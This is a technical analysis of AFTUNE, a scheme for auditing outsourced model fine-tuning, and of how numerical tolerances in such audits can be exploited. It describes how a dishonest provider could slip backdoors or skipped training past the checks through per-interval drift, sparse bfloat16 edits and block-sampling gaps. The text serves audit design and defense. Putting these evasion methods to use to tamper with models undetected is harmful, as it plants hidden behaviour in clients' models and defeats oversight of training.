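AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers over a short interval, for example four layers over eight steps. During training, the provider records the activations (the outputs that one block of layers passes to the next) and the gradients that come back. It also records the weights and the optimiser's internal state at the start and end of each interval. The provider commits to these values by sending the client a hash of every record before the client chooses which blocks to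 check.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider's other software cannot read or alter, carries out the check:

1. It loads the block's starting weights, optimiser state and inputs, and confirms that they match the hashes.
2. It repeats the block's forward pass, backward pass and weight updates.
3. It compares each result with the provider's record. The block fails if the relative L2 difference exceeds the tolerance, τ.

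Because the provider computes the hashes, a match proves only that the records have not changed since it hashed them. Checking that they were right to begin with requires the neighbouring blocks. A block's starting weights, for example, are the final weights of the block before it. This chain leads back to the client's own data and to the base model, whose hash the provider must publish before any contract exists. The provider therefore cannot tailor the base model to one client, but could still have prepared it for attacks on clients in general.

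Recording larger blocks slows training less. On Llama-3.1-8B, recording blocks of two layers and four steps lengthened training by 36%, while recording blocks of four layers and sixteen steps lengthened it by 18%. But a longer recomputation accumulates more rounding error, so larger blocks need a larger tolerance.

Adding samples to an attack cannot lower the true minimum weight change it needs, so a tolerance below the size of the smallest single-sample attack would also catch attacks on any number of samples.

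### Measured error and attack sizes

Jin and colleagues tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large. They measured recomputation error for training in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Their successful single-sample attacks, both backdoor and chosen-sample, changed the weights by orders of magnitude more than recomputation error did. The paper plots both quantities but gives no exact values in its text, so auditors get no number to use as a tolerance.

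Activations were harder to protect. AFTUNE also audits inference, when the finished model answers requests. A dishonest provider could then use the right weights but alter the activations between blocks until the answer changes. In many bfloat16 configurations, the alterations needed were smaller than the recomputation error or close to it, so any tolerance would either accept attacks or reject honest work. Switching to float32, a 32-bit format, cut the error by three to four orders of magnitude, to far below the smallest successful attack. Jin and colleagues conclude that inference audits need at least float32.

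Weights are probably easier to check than activations because each training step changes them so little. If eight steps move the weights by 0.001% of their norm, and rounding makes that movement wrong by 5%, the resulting error is 0.00005% of the norm. The model computes each activation from scratch, so a 5% error in an activation remains 5%.

Dividing by the norm of the weights can also hide skipped training. In this example, a provider could skip all eight updates and still pass a weight check with a tolerance of 0.002%. The same problem arises for whole stages of training. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, moved released language models by about 0.01% to 0.1% of their norm but changed their behaviour sharply. Measured by KL divergence, these changes affected the models'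 outputs 378 to 22,570 times as much as random changes of the same size. An auditor who accepted a total difference of 0.1% might not notice that the provider had skipped the whole stage.

### How much the attack sizes prove

The attack sizes come from perturbations that have not been proven to be the smallest that work. In Evans and Tanner's five-layer test, the perturbations found were at most 3.9 times the minimum size. A hundredfold gap between attack size and numerical error would still be large after correcting for an excess like that, but the excess in these much larger models is unknown.

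Jin and colleagues do not report how many samples they tried or how large the margins were. If they used a few samples with typical margins, the easiest sample in a large collection could need a far smaller change.

The paper gives a minimum and a maximum attack size but doesn't specify what they were taken over. They could cover different attacks, or different layers within one attack. The difference matters because the training error is the largest error in any one layer, while the attacker minimises the change to the whole model.

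The square of the whole model's relative change is the average of the squares of the layers' relative changes, weighted by each layer's share of the model's squared norm. At least one layer's relative change must therefore be at least as large as the whole model's. In a model with four layers of equal norm, a 1% change overall could be 1% in every layer, or 2% in one layer and nothing in the others.

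If the attack sizes are measured over the whole model, it is fair to compare them with the largest layer error as long as the client checks every layer, since a client who checks only some may miss the ones that changed. If the sizes are measured per layer, every altered layer will reveal the attack only when the smallest size exceeds the error.

The client should also apply the tolerance to each layer separately, since a whole-model figure can hide a large change to one layer.

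### Small changes that add up

AFTUNE starts each check from the recorded weights, so the full tolerance is available again in every interval. A provider could shift the weights by slightly less than τ each time, always in the same direction, and every block would pass even if the client checked them all. After n intervals, the total shift could approach nτ.

A provider that shifts the weights by up to the tolerance in each interval can use up a large safety margin quickly. With Jin and colleagues' default settings of 16 samples per step and eight steps per interval, one pass over 16,000 samples takes 1,000 steps, or 125 intervals. If the smallest harmful change were 100 times the tolerance, the provider could reach it within one pass, and if it were 1,000 times, within eight. These figures are rough because later training might undo part of the shift or amplify it.

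Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) raise the same objection to tolerances in *ReplayAudit*, citing a 2023 security analysis of an earlier audit scheme. A tolerance is safe against this attack only if the total change it allows over the whole run is below the smallest harmful change.

If honest errors are independent between intervals, their total should grow only as √n, so 125 errors of equal size would add up to about 11 times one error, compared with 125 times for deliberate shifts in one direction. An auditor could therefore add the signed differences between the recorded and recomputed weights across the checked blocks and look for a steady drift. Rounding can also be biased in one direction, so the auditor would need to compare these totals with those from honest runs.

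### What bfloat16 does to small edits

Bfloat16 numbers are spaced too far apart to store some small edits. Singh (2026) explains in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that the values next to a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, or about 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight. Rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than |w|/512, or about 0.2%. An attacker who adds 0.01% to every weight in a bfloat16 file therefore leaves the file unchanged.

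A successful edit could still have a relative L2 norm below 0.4%, because the attacker can leave most weights alone and move a few by one full step each. If the altered weights are of typical size, the relative L2 norm is the step size times the square root of the share of weights changed.

| Share of weights moved by one step | Relative L2 norm |
|---|---|
| All | 0.39% to 0.78% |
| 1% | 0.039% to 0.078% |
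| 0.01% | 0.0039% to 0.0078% |
| One weight in eight billion | 0.0000044% to 0.0000087% |

Rounding increases the L2 norm the attack needs. Suppose the best edit would change every weight by 0.01%, and the spacing between representable values is 0.55%. Moving a random 1.8% of the weights by a full step, each in the direction of the best edit, shifts the margin by about the same amount on average but raises the L2 norm about sevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.074%. Choosing the weights with the most influence on the margin would make this increase smaller. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a similar contrast in reinforcement learning, where rounding removed about 36% of a diffuse update's effect along the direction studied but left a sparse change almost intact.

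Many training programs keep a float32 master copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how updates too small to change the bfloat16 weights accumulate in the master copy until they cross a rounding boundary. Tampering can accumulate the same way, so the audit has to cover the master copy too. An auditor who compares only the bfloat16 weights may see no difference for many steps.

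Without a master copy, an attacker can still make small changes in every interval by moving a few weights a full step each. In a model with eight billion weights, a tolerance of 0.001% would allow about 26,000 such moves per interval, all of which could reduce the same margin.

Rounding can also make honest error look small, because a weight that rounding leaves unchanged in both the original run and the recomputation adds nothing to the error. Singh trained a robot-control model without a master copy, using AdamW, an optimiser common in language-model training. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, rounding erased 96% to 99.95% of the updates in the steps Singh checked.

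By default, Jin and colleagues trained in bfloat16 with plain stochastic gradient descent, at the same learning rate for the language models. If they kept no master copy of the weights, many recomputed weights may have matched only because neither run changed them. Their comparison with AdamW covers time and storage but not numerical error, so an auditor who uses AdamW or a master copy should measure the error again.

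### How many blocks to check

A tolerance protects only the blocks that the client checks. If an attack alters k of N blocks, and the client checks a random fraction π of them, Jin and colleagues give the chance of checking at least one altered block as

P = 1 − C(N − k, πN) / C(N, πN) ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and πN is rounded down to a whole number.

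When an attack changes 20% of the parameters and the audit checks 30% of the blocks, the reported detection rate is 51% or 76%, depending on the block size. The approximation gives the same values for two and four altered blocks. Smaller blocks raise the rate because the same edit touches more of them, but recording them slows training more.

An attacker has the best chance of avoiding detection by altering as few blocks as possible. An edit confined to one block would escape a check that samples 30% of the blocks 70% of the time. The formula also assumes that checking an altered block always reveals the edit, but an edit within the tolerance escapes at any sampling rate.

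Jin and colleagues tested two existing model-editing backdoors, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, on Llama-3.1-8B. Each altered four layers, which the paper counts as two blocks. The outputs of those blocks differed greatly from the clean outputs, so checking either block would expose the attack. If 30% of blocks are checked at random, the chance of checking at least one of the two is again 51%. But neither method was designed to stay within a tolerance, so the test provides little evidence about the smallest backdoor that could evade the audit.

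Jin and colleagues suggest checking the input block at every training step to defend against backdoors and data poisoning. This check should expose unauthorised training data but would miss a direct edit to the middle layers, where they placed BadEdit and Concept-ROT.

Xia and colleagues tried to make the checks more efficient by ranking steps on unusual changes in loss and unusually large or small weight updates. They altered five steps in each of six 200-step runs. The top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of 15 steps with a raised learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. With the ranking, a 90% chance of selecting an altered step required 19 checks instead of 74 for raised learning rates, but 92 for skipped updates in two of the three runs. A weight edit designed to be small would probably not stand out either, so random checks are safer for detecting it.

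### Tolerances in other audits

Proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, also records intermediate states and accepts small numerical differences. According to Xia and colleagues, the verifier prioritizes the steps with the largest weight updates. An attacker who spreads a small change over many steps could keep those steps from being selected, and stay within the tolerance if they were checked.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) set tolerances more carefully in *TAO*, though for inference rather than training. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of graphics processor and compared the output of every operation between devices. For each operation, they multiplied the largest difference at each percentile by three to get the tolerance. With these tolerances, none of 1,000 honest runs per model triggered a dispute, and none of their simulated attacks succeeded. Tolerances derived from rounding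 theory alone were 100 to 1,000 times looser for language models. With the tighter of two theoretical tolerances, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

The zero success rate comes from tests that left out the easiest attacks. Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong outputs by how far they trailed the top one, divided them into fifths and drew a random target from each. On Qwen3-8B, even targets from the closest fifth trailed by about 18 logits on average. The attacks changed this gap by about 0.8 logits at the normal setting and 2 at the loosest. In ordinary text, the runner-up token often trails by less than that, so an attacker who would accept any wrong token might have succeeded.

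Some attacks need no tampering during inference. Ordinary hardware differences can flip the near-ties that Möller and colleagues prepared, even in float32, and a tolerance on the outputs has to allow for those differences.

### Recomputing every bit

If the recomputation reproduces every bit, the client needs no tolerance for numerical error, and the size of the smallest attack no longer matters. The client still has to check the right block, and an exact match does not rule out poisoned data or a base model prepared for the attack.

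Exact repetition is easiest on identical equipment. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit, but the auditor needed the same type of processor and the same software. For a model with seven billion weights, recording a run so that it could be repeated exactly lengthened training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the processor's operations repeatable.

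Matching results across different hardware also requires performing operations in the same order, which *Verde* (2025) enforces in software. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides a tool for auditing any step of a language model's pretraining on NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs or Apple chips. *CertiSum* (2026) reports that training in a low-precision format gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors and is often faster than bfloat16 training.

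A verifier can also imitate the provider's hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA graphics processors on an ordinary processor, provided that the verifier knows which graphics processor model was used. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a provider using NVIDIA hardware can allow exact verification without slowing down, as long as it records the hardware and software details and avoids one class of operations whose order can vary.

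AFTUNE already relies on exact repetition to reconstruct weights. By default, the provider saves the weights only at every eighth interval. It reconstructs the others when the client asks for them, and they must match the earlier hashes bit for bit. The trusted hardware then repeats the block on a different kind of processor, which is why AFTUNE needs a tolerance. Emulating the provider's arithmetic on that processor could remove the need for a tolerance, if the emulation were fast enough.

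### Setting a tolerance

An auditor who cannot recompute every bit could set a tolerance as follows:

1. Compare hashes for everything that should not change, including the base model, the training data and any frozen weights. Some fine-tuning methods train only small added matrices, so the tolerance need apply only to those.
2. Measure honest error with the model, optimiser, number format, block size and hardware that the audit will use. Take the largest error in each layer over many blocks, multiply it by a safety factor such as three, and test the result on new honest runs. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% per comparison would flag about 63% of honest runs in an audit with 1,000 independent comparisons.
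3. Attack many samples separately, with every layer free to change and any wrong answer accepted. Repeat each search and shrink the successful edits. Take the smallest edit, not the average, and divide it by an allowance for overshoot.
4. Divide that figure by the number of intervals in the whole run. The result is the upper limit on the tolerance.
5. Measure how far honest training moves each layer in one interval. Lower the limit if necessary, so that skipped work also fails the check.
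6. Set the tolerance between the honest error and the upper limit. If the honest error is higher, use greater precision or exact recomputation.
7. Choose how many blocks to check by assuming that the attacker alters only one.

For example, suppose the largest honest error is 0.0001% and the safety factor raises it to 0.0003%. The smallest attack found is 0.5%, and an allowance of five for overshoot lowers it to 0.1%. Divided over 125 intervals, this gives an upper limit of 0.0008%, so a tolerance of 0.0005% would work if honest training moves each layer by clearly more than that in every interval. Over 1,000 intervals, the upper limit falls to 0.0001%, below the 0.0003% minimum, so no tolerance would work. The allowance of five is a judgement, so even the shorter run has no proven guarantee.
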